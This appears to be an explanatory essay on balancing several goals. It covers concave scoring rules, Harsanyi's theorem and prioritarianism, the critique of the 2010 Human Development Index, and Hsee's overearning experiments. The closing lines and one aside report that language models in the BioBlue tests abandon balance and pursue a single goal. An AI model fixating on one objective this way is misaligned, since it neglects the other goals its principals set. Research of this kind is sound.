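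Hammerton builds on this idea in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, arguing that wellbeing depends on both the quantity of goods in a life and how evenly they are spread, so (5, 5) could be better than (3, 8) despite its smaller total. Under the logarithmic rule, (5, 5) also scores slightly higher, but under the square-root rule (3, 8) does.

Hammerton takes no stand on whether (5, 5) could be better than (5, 10), which has more of one good and no less of the other. Anyone who thinks it could be is recommending underperformance. Rejecting that view still leaves a levelling-down problem if balance is good in its own right. A musician who drops from (5, 10) to (5, 5) by losing half her skill would then have gained balance, though not enough to make up for the loss. A concave sum avoids this problem because her music term falls and nothing else changes.

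### The case for the specialist

Hammerton retells an example that Hurka took from the philosopher Hastings Rashdall. Charles Darwin's health allowed him at most three hours of work a day, and his scientific habits had dulled his imagination. Rashdall asked who would give up the discovery of the origin of species so that Darwin could go on enjoying Wordsworth. Darwin himself reportedly told a daughter that if he could live again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day.

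Hammerton thinks Rashdall was right about the meaning of Darwin's life and Darwin was right about his own wellbeing. He proposes that a life's meaning depends on the quantity of goods in it, while its wellbeing also depends on their balance. In support, he notes that the lives philosophers usually cite as the most meaningful, such as Marie Curie's and Einstein's, tend to be lopsided. Leonardo da Vinci was an exception, but his range doesn't seem to make his life more meaningful than theirs.

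Hammerton's other example is Parfit. As a student, Parfit excelled at history, played jazz trumpet, wrote poetry and edited a magazine. Later he gave himself so completely to philosophy that, according to his sister, he and his partner took two holidays in 35 years. On Hammerton's account, Parfit gave up wellbeing for meaning, so his life was over-optimized by the standard of wellbeing but not by the standard of meaning. This neatly reconciles the two judgments, but it assumes that we can add up the value of philosophy, jazz and family life well enough to know that the specialized life contained more.

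Specializing also has a practical advantage, because skills often improve faster the more time a person puts in. Suppose *h* hours on either of two skills produce *h*²/10 units of achievement in that skill, so that ten hours produce 10 units but five produce only 2.5. A person with ten hours who maximizes the plain total should spend them all on one skill. Under the square-root rule, every division of the time scores the same. If achievement rises faster still, as *h*³/100, spending all ten hours on one skill scores higher under the square-root rule too, at 3.16 compared with 2.24 for an even split. Under the logarithmic rule, five hours on each skill is best in both cases.

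A violinist who practises ten hours a day may therefore value balance as much as someone who divides the day between two instruments. Hurka weighed such practical benefits and drawbacks against the value of balance, and concluded that for most people the best life is moderately specialized. This makes it hard to diagnose over-optimizing from how people spend their time.

### The double-counting objection

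The balanced agent in the ten-hours example still maximizes a single score. A theorem in economics supports the stronger claim that, if the scores for each goal are right, the overall score should often be a plain weighted sum. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* that utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick took it for granted that we should add up people's wellbeing. The economist John Harsanyi argued for doing so, and published his best-known theorem in 1955.

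The theorem uses "utility" in a technical sense. Utilities are numbers assigned to outcomes so that a person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. If someone is indifferent between $100 for certain and an even chance of $300 or nothing, then the utility of $100 is halfway between the utilities of $0 and $300. The first $100 therefore adds as much utility as the next $200, so the utilities already include diminishing returns.

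Harsanyi made three assumptions:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles fit utilities of this kind.
2. So do the preferences of an impartial observer who ranks gambles on behalf of everyone.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the observer is indifferent too.

It follows that the observer ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. To see why a concave rule *f* fails, take two profiles of utilities, *x* and *y*. An even chance of *x* or *y* gives each person the same average utility as the profile halfway between them (assuming some outcome would produce that profile). Everyone is therefore indifferent between the gamble and the halfway profile, so the observer must be too:

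*f*(½*x* + ½*y*) = ½*f*(*x*) + ½*f*(*y*)

For a strictly concave rule, the left side is always greater than the right, as in the ten-hours example, so no such rule can meet all three assumptions.

Multi-attribute utility theory, a branch of decision analysis, has a similar result for one agent with several goals. If the agent cares only about the odds for each goal separately, and not about which results occur together, its overall utility is a weighted sum, *k*₁*u*₁(*x*₁) + *k*₂*u*₂(*x*₂) + …, with one utility function for each goal. Each *u* can curve as much as the agent's preferences require, but no further curve is applied to the sum.

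This becomes an objection to concave rules. Suppose the agent with ten hours has √*money* and √*wellbeing* as its utilities, in the technical sense. It should maximize their sum by working six hours, which gives it 18 units of money and 8 of wellbeing. If someone worried about over-optimizing applies another square root to each term, the agent works about 5.3 hours and gets 16 units of money and 9.3 of wellbeing. The agent prefers the first result, because its utilities already included the diminishing returns that the second root counts again. Without the second root, "don't over-optimize" only means "optimize the right function." If someone works all ten hours, either they have the wrong utility for money or they have no reason to work less.

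The charge of double counting fails against a person who values balance itself. Compare an even chance of (4, 4) or (0, 0) with an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4). Each goal has the same odds in both gambles, so the theory's condition requires indifference. Someone who values balance for its own sake has a reason to prefer the first gamble, because both of its outcomes are balanced. To represent that preference without double counting, the agent's utility function needs a term that combines the goals, such as a positive constant times *u*₁*u*₂. A concave sum has no such term, so it can't represent this preference.

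The charge of double counting also doesn't apply when the inputs are dollars, hours or test marks. Those measures don't already include diminishing returns, so a concave rule counts them only once. Double counting is a risk when someone applies the rule to ratings of how satisfied they are or how much a result is worth to them, because those ratings may already reflect diminishing returns.

### Scoring outcomes or scoring averages

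Prioritarians can reply that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people weigh risks and need not measure how well off people are. If cautious people choose between gambles as though maximizing the square root of their wellbeing, adding up their utilities gives a sum of square roots of wellbeing. This sum has the form of the priority view and is consistent with the theorem, but its curve comes from people's caution. Prioritarians who want the curve to express moral importance, whatever people's attitude to risk, must give up one of the theorem's assumptions.

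The reply also requires a difference between how much a benefit helps a person and how much it improves the outcome. Parfit mentions sceptics who doubt that the two differ. He believes these sceptics can be answered but does not try to answer them, and he notes that their doubt would also undermine egalitarian views.

The drawback appears when outcomes are uncertain. A square-root rule can score every possible outcome and then average the scores, or it can average each person's wellbeing across outcomes and then score the result. Economists call the first method ex post and the second ex ante.

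| Option | Average of the outcomes' scores | Score of the average levels |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) for certain | 2 | 2 |
| Even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4) | 2 | 2.83 |
| Even chance of (4, 4) or (0, 0) | 2 | 2.83 |
| (2, 2) for certain | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Someone who scores outcomes is indifferent between (1, 1) for certain and an even gamble on (4, 0) or (0, 4), though the gamble gives each person an average of 2. They would choose (1.1, 1.1) over the gamble, lowering each person's expected wellbeing from 2 to 1.1. Someone who scores each person's average treats the gamble as equal to (2, 2) for certain, though it is sure to leave one person with nothing.

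Parfit scores outcomes, and accepts that this can favor an act that gives everyone a lower expected gain. He imagines two strangers, Tom and Ted, one at level 10 and the other at 80, with each equally likely to be the worse off. We can raise either the worse-off man to 20 or the better-off man to 91. Helping the better-off man gives each of them an expected gain of 5.5 rather than 5, yet Parfit would help the worse-off man. (If we score levels by their square roots, helping the worse-off man adds 1.31 and helping the better-off man adds 0.60.) He argues that an act can be worse for everyone in expectation without being worse for everyone in fact, and here it is better for the man who needs help most.

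In *A new counterexample to prioritarianism*, Ord (2015) shows that the view sometimes favours acts that increase inequality, lower the total and make everyone worse off in expectation. The square-root rule can do all three at once. It scores an even chance of (4, 4) or (0, 0) at 2, and (1.5, 0.8) for certain at 2.12. The rule therefore favours the certain option, even though it is unequal, its total is 2.3 compared with an average of 4 for the gamble, and both people can expect less from it. Parfit could still say that the certain option helps both people in the case where they would otherwise have nothing. But neither person has to lose for the other to gain, and both would take the gamble if they cared only about their own expected wellbeing.

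Scoring outcomes has a smaller drawback when the goals belong to one life. An agent that prefers (1.1, 1.1) to an even chance of (4, 0) or (0, 4) accepts lower average amounts of both money and friendship, but these are not people whose prospects could be made worse. If the figures are raw amounts, this preference is ordinary caution. It is a mistake only if the figures are already the agent's utilities, since the agent would then be choosing against its own preferences. Scoring averages looks worse for a one-off choice, because the gamble's average, (2, 2), is not an outcome the agent could get.

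When an agent acts repeatedly, whether it neglects a goal depends on the period over which it is judged. A diligent student before an exam will look unbalanced over a week but sensible over a year. Suppose the agent spends one day at (4, 0) and the next at (0, 4). If it scores each day separately, the two days get 4 points in total, while two days at (2, 2) would get 5.66. If it scores the combined amounts, the two plans tie, because both add up to (4, 4). Parfit similarly asks whether priority should go to people who are worse off at the time or over their whole lives.

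### One person or many

Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009), in *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, object that the priority view treats risks to one person like conflicts between people. In their main example, a person has even odds of a very severe impairment or a slight one, and must choose a treatment now. One treatment would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one, so the person could sit up unaided all day but would still need help to move about. The other would cure the slight impairment. They cite surveys in which people tend to be indifferent between the two treatments, which suggests that both bring equal gains in utility.

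For one person, then, either treatment seems reasonable. But if half of a group will have each impairment, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think we should help the people who will be worse off. The priority view can't explain this shift, because it gives a benefit at a low level the same extra weight in both cases. They argue that the shift occurs because a chance of one benefit can compensate a person for missing another, but can't compensate somebody else. In *Prioritarianism and the separateness of persons* (2012), Otsuka separates two objections to the priority view. It leaves out the justification that an act was a person's own best bet, and it leaves out the competing claims that arise only between different people.

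Parfit replies with another version of Tom's case, in which our choice affects nobody else. Tom has even odds of being at 10 or 80, and we can arrange to help him in one outcome or the other. From Tom's point of view, his odds and possible benefits are the same as in the version with Ted. Otsuka agrees that we should help whoever is worse off when Ted is involved. Parfit asks why, if Tom could complain in that version when we fail to help him at level 10, he couldn't make the same complaint when he is the only person affected.

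Otsuka might answer that with two people, somebody is certain to be badly off. Parfit doubts that this certainty matters, arguing that if saving ten lives for certain is better than saving five for certain, a half chance of saving ten is also better than a half chance of saving five. He adds that even when our act affects only Tom, Tom may be worse off than most people, so egalitarians also have a reason to help him at level 10. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this, and say their objection concerns one-person cases considered apart from such comparisons. Parfit's argument from Tom's point of view is hard to refute, but it may show only that we should reconsider the case with Ted.

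Porter (2012), in *In Defence of the Priority View*, argues that the priority view does respond to the separateness of persons, though it may disregard the unity of one person's life. *The priority view* (2018), another defence, questions whether moral judgement should shift at all between cases involving one person and cases involving many. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the separateness of persons*, accept the shift but find that an egalitarianism concerned only with unequal outcomes cannot explain it either. Voorhoeve, in *Equality for prospective people*, defends a version of egalitarianism that also counts equality in people's prospects, including the prospects of people who might never exist. O'Brien (2026), in *Why It Matters That Some Are Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed*, examines a case of Otsuka's where the priority view seems to explain why one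 outcome is better and egalitarianism seems unable to.

Neither side of this dispute offers much support for giving neglected goals extra weight. If Otsuka and Voorhoeve are right, someone choosing for one person, setting aside other people's levels, may maximize that person's expected utility with no further curve. If Parfit is right, a further curve applies even for one person, but to how well off the person is overall. Suppose Tom has plenty of money and no friends, but is still at level 80 overall. The priority view gives no special urgency to finding him friends, because he is not one of the badly off people it prioritizes.

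## The Human Development Index after 2010

Since 1990 the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has ranked countries by the Human Development Index (HDI), which was originally the ordinary average of three scores, for health, education and income. A high score on one goal could therefore fully make up for a low score on another. In 2010 UNDP switched to the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, which is Atkinson's rule at ε = 1. The economist Martin Ravallion, who became the main critic of the change, explains in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (2011) that UNDP wanted to stop treating the three goals as perfect substitutes.

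### From an average to a product

Suppose a country scores 0.9 on health, 0.9 on education and 0.3 on income. Its average, used under the old rule, is 0.70, and its geometric mean, used under the new rule, is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3)^(1/3), or about 0.62. A country that scores 0.7 on all three gets 0.70 under both rules, so it ties with the uneven country under the old rule and ranks higher under the new one. If the uneven country's income score then fell to 0.2, perfect scores on health and education would more than make up for the loss under the old rule, raising the average to 0.73, but not under the new rule, where the geometric mean would fall to about 0.58.

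UNDP first has to put years of life, years of schooling and dollars on a common scale from 0 to 1. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for each indicator and calculate

score = (actual − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | Reason for the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 20 | 85 | No country fell below it in the 20th century |
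| Schooling a child can expect (years) | 0 | 18 | Societies can exist without formal education |
| Average schooling of adults (years) | 0 | 15 | The same |
| National income per person (dollars, adjusted for prices) | 100 | 75,000 | Official figures for very poor economies miss much subsistence and unpaid work |

The formula uses logarithms of the actual, minimum and maximum income values because, according to UNDP, each additional dollar does less to expand people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. The two schooling scores are combined in an ordinary average, so a higher score on one can fully offset a lower score on the other. UNDP accepts this because many developing countries have adults with little schooling but are eager to get every child into school.

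Benin, for example, had a life expectancy of 60.8 years in 2023 and an income of $3,806 per person. Its scores were 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income, so its HDI was 0.515.

UNDP intends income above $75,000 per person to add nothing to the HDI, which creates a small exception to the rule that more is better. Wasting income never raises a country's score, but above that maximum it doesn't lower the score either. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025) lists Brunei's income at $75,827 per person, so Brunei could have wasted $827 per person without changing its HDI.

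The latest edition, UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), appeared on 1 December 2026 and seems to use the same formula. Bhagatkar (2026), in *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700*, gives the report's figures for India: a life expectancy of 72.5 years, 13 years of expected schooling, 7.3 years of average adult schooling and an income of $10,332. With the 2025 minimums and maximums, these figures give an HDI of 0.699, and rounding in the inputs could explain the difference from the published 0.700. The 2026 report also introduced a Nature Relationship Index, but UNDP published it separately instead of adding it to the HDI as a fourth score.

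### Unevenness between people

A country can have three equal scores while a few of its people have most of the money and schooling. UNDP therefore also publishes an inequality-adjusted HDI. For each good, it calculates Atkinson's index of inequality across the population, at ε = 1, and reduces the score by that proportion. It then takes the geometric mean of the three reduced scores. In the technical notes' example, Nepal's HDI for 2023 falls from 0.622 to 0.437, a loss of about 30%. India's loss in the 2026 report is also 30%, according to Bhagatkar.

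The adjustment brings back the problem of the zero point. Many adults have had no schooling, which would make the geometric mean zero, so UNDP adds one year to everybody's schooling before measuring inequality. The amount added affects the measured inequality. For two people with 0 and 9 years of schooling, adding one year gives an Atkinson index of 0.43, but adding a tenth of a year gives 0.79.

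The adjusted index has another weakness, which UNDP names as the main one. It measures inequality separately for each good, so it doesn't show whether the same people are deprived of all of them. Suppose one person has 1 unit of schooling and 9 of income, and another has 9 of schooling and 1 of income. The adjusted index would be the same if one of them had 9 of both and the other had 1 of both. Correcting this would require a single survey covering every good for each person, which many countries don't have.

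### The price of a year of life

Any formula that combines life expectancy and income implies a rate of exchange between them. For the HDI, the rate is the extra income per person that would keep the index unchanged if life expectancy fell by one year. It can be worked out from the product inside the cube root. Leaving out constants, that product is

(*L* − 20) × *E* × ln(*y*/100)

where *L* is life expectancy, *E* is the education score and *y* is income. A small gain in life expectancy raises the product in the proportion 1/(*L* − 20) per year. A small gain in income raises it in the proportion 1/(*y* ln(*y*/100)) per dollar. Dividing the first by the second gives

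price of a year of life = *y* ln(*y*/100) / (*L* − 20)

For Benin in 2023 this is about $340, or 9% of average income. (The rate applies to small changes. Making up for a whole lost year would take about $364.)

Ravallion, then the World Bank's director of development research, criticized these implied prices in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. Using the 2010 index and 2008 incomes, he put the price of a year of life at $0.51 in Zimbabwe (the poorest country), $5.51 in Liberia, and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' life expectancy by a year but raised their annual incomes by 52 cents each would therefore have counted as progress on the index.

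Income differences alone don't account for the gap between countries in the price of a year of life. That price was over 17,000 times higher in the richest country than in the poorest, while average income was 460 times higher. As a share of income, the price was under 0.3% in Zimbabwe, 1.7% in Liberia and around 10% in rich countries.

### How the formula makes life cheap in poor countries

Part of the gap comes from the logarithm of income, which the old index also used. A rich country needs more extra dollars than a poor one for the same gain in its income score. If UNDP took the ordinary average of today's scores, the price of a year of life would be ln(750)/65, or 10.2%, of average income in every country. The logarithm therefore accounts for the factor of 460 and leaves a factor of about 37 unexplained.

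The rest comes from the geometric mean, which multiplies the old price by the ratio of the income score to the health score:

new price = old price × (income score / health score)

The geometric mean gives more weight to whichever score is lower. In a poor country, that score is usually income, so an extra dollar raises the index more and an extra year of life is valued at fewer dollars. Ravallion found that the switch to the geometric mean lowered the value of longevity in all but eight of 169 countries. The formula implies that this value fell where the income score was lower than the health score.

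UNDP changed the index in 2010 so that no goal could fully make up for another, but in nearly every country the change made it easier for income to make up for lost years of life. The new index protects against neglecting health only when the health score falls below the income score. For a country with an income of $700 per person, that happens at a life expectancy of about 39.

The minimum values determine how extreme the prices become. As income approaches its minimum, the income score approaches zero, and so does the price of a year of life. The price in Zimbabwe was under 0.3% of its income, which is possible only if that income was at most about a fifth above the minimum then in use. The table shows how the price changes for a country with an income of $700 and a life expectancy of 58.

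| Minimum income | Minimum life expectancy | Price of a year of life | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | 20 | $2.84 | 0.4% |
| $100 (current) | 20 (current) | $36 | 5% |
| $10 | 20 | $78 | 11% |
| $100 | 40 | $76 | 11% |

The country is identical in each of these rows. UNDP justifies its minimums by history and missing data, not by how much income a year of life is worth.

With the current minimum of $100, the results are less extreme for most countries. Kuwait had a life expectancy of 80.4 years and an income of $56,612 in 2023, which gives an implied price of about $5,900 for a year of life, or 10.5% of income, compared with 9% in Benin. Kuwait's price is about 17 times Benin's and its income is about 15 times Benin's, so the logarithm explains almost all of the difference in price. The old index also valued life in proportion to income, so the objection that a year of life should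 not be worth fewer dollars in Benin applies to both versions.

### Whether the prices matter

UNDP's first public reply concerned rankings. The economists William Easterly and Laura Freschi had used Ravallion's paper to argue that the new formula made Africa look much worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied on behalf of UNDP's report office that people should judge the method by whether it makes sense, not by which region it favours. The effect on Africa was small anyway, since its average HDI was 62.3% of the world average under the new rule and would have been 64.1% under the old one.

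This doesn't answer the complaint about prices, because that complaint was about the method. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, reports that Rodríguez considered the trade-offs irrelevant to the index and thought it "incorrect" to calculate them. Ravallion pointed out that UNDP had itself rejected the old index because it thought the trade-offs were too constant. UNDP can't consistently use trade-offs as a reason for changing the formula and then dismiss the new formula's trade-offs when someone calculates them.

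A better defence starts from UNDP's view of income as a stand-in for capabilities. On that view, the index compares a longer life with the other things people can do with more money, and a price in dollars misdescribes the comparison. The price would be right if 52 cents expanded a Zimbabwean's capabilities as much as a year of life, but the only evidence for this is the shape of the curve near a minimum that UNDP chose.

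The trade-offs also look strange when they don't involve money. In Benin, one more year of average adult schooling would raise the education score from 0.396 to 0.429, enough to offset a loss of about three years of life expectancy in the index. Ravallion similarly objected to the weight on schooling because he found that the implied dollar value of schooling was many times its economic return.

Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi (2011), in *The HDI 2010*, defended the new formula at greater length and attributed the index's popularity to its simplicity. Ravallion replied in *The human development index* that some of the undesirable features were new and others dated from the old index. Anyone can check a country's score with a calculator, but most readers who follow the rankings would not think to work out how much income the index treats as equal to an extra year of life. Ravallion says the Human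 Development Reports had never discussed these trade-offs explicitly.

How much the prices matter depends partly on how people use the index. Some odd prices are acceptable in a rough summary of how countries are doing, because no government can actually buy a year of its citizens' lives for 52 cents. But a government that set out to maximize its HDI would need the prices to be right, because it would look for the trades that raise the index most. It might let its health system decay as long as the economy grew a little, a case Ravallion raises.

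### A gentler curve

UNDP could have moved away from perfect substitution without going as far as the geometric mean. *A reconsideration of the tradeoffs in the new human development index* shows that another form of imperfect substitution gives the same rankings as an index the economist Satya Chakravarty proposed in 2003. Chakravarty's index averages powers of the scores, such as their square roots. Ravallion favoured an index of this kind.

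Atkinson's formula can be used to compare these options. With inequality aversion ε, the price of a year of life is its price under the ordinary average multiplied by (income score / health score)^ε. For the country with an income of $700 and a life expectancy of 58, that price is $71 under the ordinary average, $51 under square roots, $36 under the geometric mean and $18 at ε = 2. Raising ε therefore lowers the value placed on a year of life in a country whose income score is below its health score, even if the aim was to protect health more strongly.

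A gentler curve also has drawbacks. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but finds that the HDI ranks countries more sensibly. The paper traces each fault to particular axioms and shows how to build an index that avoids both faults.

Ravallion suspected that UNDP had not adequately considered which trade-offs were acceptable, since for twenty years it had clearly intended its reports to place a high value on health. If so, the aim of preventing neglect was sensible, but it didn't determine what the formula would treat as neglected. In most countries the formula treated income as neglected, a result that depended on where UNDP had set the zeros. After Ravallion published the prices, UNDP defended the geometric mean and kept it, but did not argue that 51 cents was a reasonable price for a year of life.

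## Experiments in which people earn more than they can use

*Overearning* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) defines overearning as giving up leisure to earn more than one needs. In its laboratory experiments, people did this even when it made them less happy. Extra earnings in the experiments were worth nothing, which avoided the kind of dispute Ravallion and UNDP had over how much income a year of life is worth.

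### Chocolates that nobody could take home

Each participant sat at a computer with headphones. For the first five minutes, they could relax to piano music from a video game, or press a key that interrupted the music with a brief, unpleasant noise like wood being sawed. The music stood for leisure and the noise for work. After a set number of noises, the participant earned a chocolate. In the next five minutes, participants could eat as many of their chocolates as they liked, but had to leave the rest behind. They knew these rules from the start. According to Chuniversiteit's *You really shouldn’t spend so much time working*, the researchers told them that their only goal was to make themselves as happy as possible during the experiment.

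People may have good reasons to work long hours, such as saving for retirement or emergencies, leaving money to their children, or enjoying their jobs. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes how the experiment's design ruled these reasons out. Participants lost any chocolate they didn't eat, so they had nothing to save or pass on, and the noise made the work unpleasant. Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist at the University of Chicago, considered the artificial setting an advantage because the usual reasons could not explain any overearning.

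Participants in the high-earning group got a chocolate for every 20 noises. They earned 10.7 chocolates on average and ate 4.3. The low-earning group needed 120 noises for each chocolate and earned 2.5. To find out how many would have been enough, the researchers described the procedure to other people and asked how many chocolates they would want, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *High Earnings Can Hamper Happiness*. The average answer was about four (3.75, according to HuffPost). The high earners ate roughly that number but earned more than twice as many.

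Earning the 4.3 chocolates they ate would have taken high earners about 86 noises, but on average they sat through about 215. Stopping earlier would have given them as much chocolate to eat and more music, so by pushing one goal too far they made a choice that was not Pareto-efficient. One or two spare chocolates would be sensible insurance against misjudging one's appetite, but six is a lot when other people could predict the right number so closely.

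### Working until tired

Hsee and colleagues attribute overearning to "mindless accumulation", meaning that people work until they feel tired instead of until they have enough. They speculate that the habit dates from times when people gathered resources merely to survive and could hardly have too much. (Tiredness does at least stop people eventually. It would not stop a language model that fixates on one goal, a problem the next section covers.)

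Their main evidence is that both groups listened to the noise for about the same length of time. The averages imply that the high earners listened to roughly 215 noises and the low earners to 300. If everyone had aimed for four chocolates, the high earners would have listened to 80 and the low earners to 480.

Working the same amount at any rate of pay is not in itself a mistake, since the agent with logarithms in the ten-hours example does so. Chicago Booth Review reports that American output per hour more than quadrupled between 1950 and 2012, while the average working year fell only from 1,963 hours to 1,790. If all Americans valued money and leisure by the logarithmic formula, they would not have cut their hours. The behavior in the laboratory is a mistake because people earned chocolate that they did not eat.

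A concave rule could produce the same mistake. Suppose a participant maximizes the logarithm of chocolates earned plus the logarithm of minutes of music. Going from 4 chocolates to 11 adds 1.01 to the first term, even if the participant will eat none of the extra seven. This participant would spend half the time on noise at any earning rate, and at a high rate would leave most of the chocolates uneaten. The rule applies diminishing returns to chocolates earned, which are only a proxy for chocolates enjoyed. If it counted only chocolates eaten, the first term would stop rising at about four and the participant would go back to the music.

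### A question and a cap

In a second experiment, participants earned jokes instead of chocolates and had to read all of them within three minutes. The more jokes they earned, the faster each one disappeared from the screen. The best number was 6.6 on average, or about 27 seconds per joke. Participants who received no prompt earned 11.3, or about 16 seconds per joke.

The researchers asked the other participants beforehand how many jokes they wanted. These participants earned 6.9 jokes on average and reported being significantly happier. The question only made them think about what they already wanted, and gave them no new information about jokes or reason to value them less.

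The third experiment used chocolates again, and participants earned one for every 10 noises. The researchers told everyone that they would at some point see a message about whether they could earn more. It appeared when they had earned 12. Some participants learned that they could keep earning, and others that they had reached the limit, though they could still listen to the noise.

According to Chuniversiteit, participants earned an average of about 15 chocolates without the cap and about 9 with it, while both groups ate about 7. The capped group also listened to less noise and more music. They were happier both while earning and while eating, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Retirement Game*. Since both groups ate about the same amount, the difference in happiness didn't come from eating more chocolate.

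### Persistence, greed and practice

In Aubrey Daniels International's *Overearning?*, the psychologist Andy Lattal objects to calling this behavior mindless. He argues that people do more of whatever rewards them, so something in the task must have been rewarding, and that persistence or the satisfaction of accumulating could explain the result. In his view, the experiment showed only that college students earned more chocolates than they ate. He also doubts that self-ratings measure happiness well.

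In the cap experiment, participants whose earnings were capped listened to less noise although they were free to continue, so the noise itself was probably not the reward. Collecting chocolates may have been the reward, but then the cap should have made people less happy. Capped participants instead rated themselves happier, although Lattal distrusts those ratings.

Later research on greed further supports his objection. *When enough is not enough* (2020) repeated the laboratory work with 153 people and found that greedier participants overearned more. A follow-up survey of 297 people suggested that this is because greedy people find the pursuit of wealth more important, though they find the work no less unpleasant. Some overearning that looks like inattention may therefore reflect what people want. In another study of 472 people, the greedier ones valued money more than time, which was associated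 with lower wellbeing. *Insatiable desires*, a dissertation on greed, found that greedy people had more economic success but felt lonelier and had shorter relationships.

The 2020 paper also reports a laboratory experiment with 185 people, 133 of whom returned for a second session. They overearned less the second time, which suggests that part of the behaviour was a mistake they could learn from, although the 52 people who didn't return might have differed from the rest. Overearning did not disappear with practice, and greedier people still overearned more.

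### Choosing money over happiness

Outside the laboratory, money that adds nothing to a person's own happiness can still serve their other goals. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) surveyed 2,699 people: patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, Cornell University students and a national sample of adults. The researchers described pairs of options and asked which one people would choose and which would make them happier, though some people got only one of the two questions. One scenario offered a choice between a job paying $80,000 a year that allows about 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allows about 6.

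People who answered both questions gave matching answers 83% of the time on average. When the answers differed, people usually chose the money and expected the other option to make them happier.

| Choice | Group | Chose money, expected more happiness from the other option | The reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| $140,000 or more sleep | Denver patients | 12% | 1% |
| $140,000 or more sleep | National sample | 7% | 1% |
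| $140,000 or more sleep | Cornell students | 23% | 1% |
| Higher pay or a city with friends | Denver patients | 14% | 2% |
| Saving $500 or a family gathering | Cornell students | 12% | 5% |

The students' figures exclude those who expected no difference in happiness. Only a minority chose money when they expected the other option to make them happier, but this tendency appeared in all seven scenarios that set money against something else.

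To find out why, the researchers asked the students how each option would affect 11 other parts of their lives. Expected happiness was by far the best predictor of choice. Each one-point increase in expected happiness (on a seven-point scale) went with a 0.46-point increase in how strongly students favoured an option (on a six-point scale). With expected happiness held constant, a sense of purpose added 0.12 per point, control over their lives and their family's happiness added 0.08 each, and social status added 0.06.

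The gap between what students chose and what they expected to make them happier was often wider in decisions they considered important. In one scenario from the survey by Benjamin and colleagues, students chose between a fascinating summer internship that wouldn't advance their career and a boring one that would help them get a job. Of the students who saw a difference in happiness, 35% expected the fascinating one to make them happier but chose the boring one. Between a free apple and a free orange, only 5% chose the fruit they expected to make them less happy.

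Hsee had interpreted similar gaps in earlier work as mistakes, on the theory that people give too much weight to things they can count, such as pay, and too little to how they will feel. When asked about any such choices they might have made, only 7% of the students called them mistakes, though 23% thought they would regret them. Many said they had weighed their own happiness against that of family and friends, or against long-term success.

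These choices were hypothetical, and people may be poor judges of their own mistakes. Asking the same people both questions may also have exaggerated the gap between the share choosing an option and the share expecting it to make them happier. When different people answered each question, the average gap fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points. But a gap remained, and the students' explanations for it are plausible.

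### A mistake by one's own standard

The experiment gave people one goal, their own happiness, and removed any other use for extra chocolates. A participant who left six chocolates uneaten had therefore clearly made a mistake by listening to noise to earn them. A student who takes a boring internship is not so clearly mistaken, because giving up an enjoyable summer improves their chance of getting a job.

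Overearners in this sense already get diminishing returns from chocolate. After about four chocolates, another one does little or nothing for them, but they keep working as if it did. A concave rule describes their error accurately, since it identifies the point at which another chocolate is no longer worth the noise. Giving them the rule would not necessarily help, because their values are already concave. They need to stop and consult those values, as the question about jokes made them do.

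Under a concave rule that counts only pay and the person's own happiness, a survey respondent who chose money for their family's sake could be wrongly classed as fixated on money. Choosing money over happiness therefore does not by itself show that someone is over-optimizing.

Most long working hours are hard to classify this way. *Revisiting Keynes' Predictions About Work and Leisure* (Kaplan, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) discusses why full-time workers in rich countries still average 35 to 42 hours a week, when the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that 15 would be enough within a century. Some people have insecure jobs and need the money for food and housing. Others raise their idea of what is enough as they earn more, or find effort rewarding in itself. Many employers treat long hours as a sign of commitment and offer few part-time jobs. A junior investment banker may be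 expected to work 80 hours a week, whereas Hsee's participants could go back to the music whenever they liked.

Hsee presents overearning at work as a possibility for field studies to test. Those studies would also have to count effects on other people, which the laboratory experiments left out. He and his colleagues suggest that overearners have less time for the people they love and pressure their peers to work more.

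### When a cap helps

A cap only removes options, so it shouldn't improve the choices of someone who already picks what makes them happiest. The capped group's higher ratings are further evidence that the uncapped group was making a mistake, unless the cap helped by sparing people a decision. The ratings also give some support to fixed limits, discussed later as a rule for goals with a point of "enough".

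But this limit suited the task. Participants ate about 7 chocolates on average, so a cap of 12 still let most of them earn as many as they would have eaten. A cap of 5 would have kept them from earning some of those chocolates. In the first experiment, a cap of 12 would have made little difference to the low earners, who earned 2.5 on average. Whoever sets a limit needs a rough idea of how much is enough. If the people it applies to can work that out for themselves, asking them to do so may work as well as a limit. The participants who first thought about how many jokes they wanted came within 0.3 of the best number.

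A limit is also harder to justify when the surplus has other uses. A cap on pay that ruled out the $140,000 job would have left everyone in the survey with the job that allowed more sleep. It would have denied 12% of the Denver patients a job they wanted but expected to make them less happy, and another 29% a job they wanted and expected to make them happier.

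## Language models asked to keep two goals in balance

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models keep several goals in balance over many steps when the rewards favour balance. The models often balanced the goals at first but then pursued one goal for the rest of the run.

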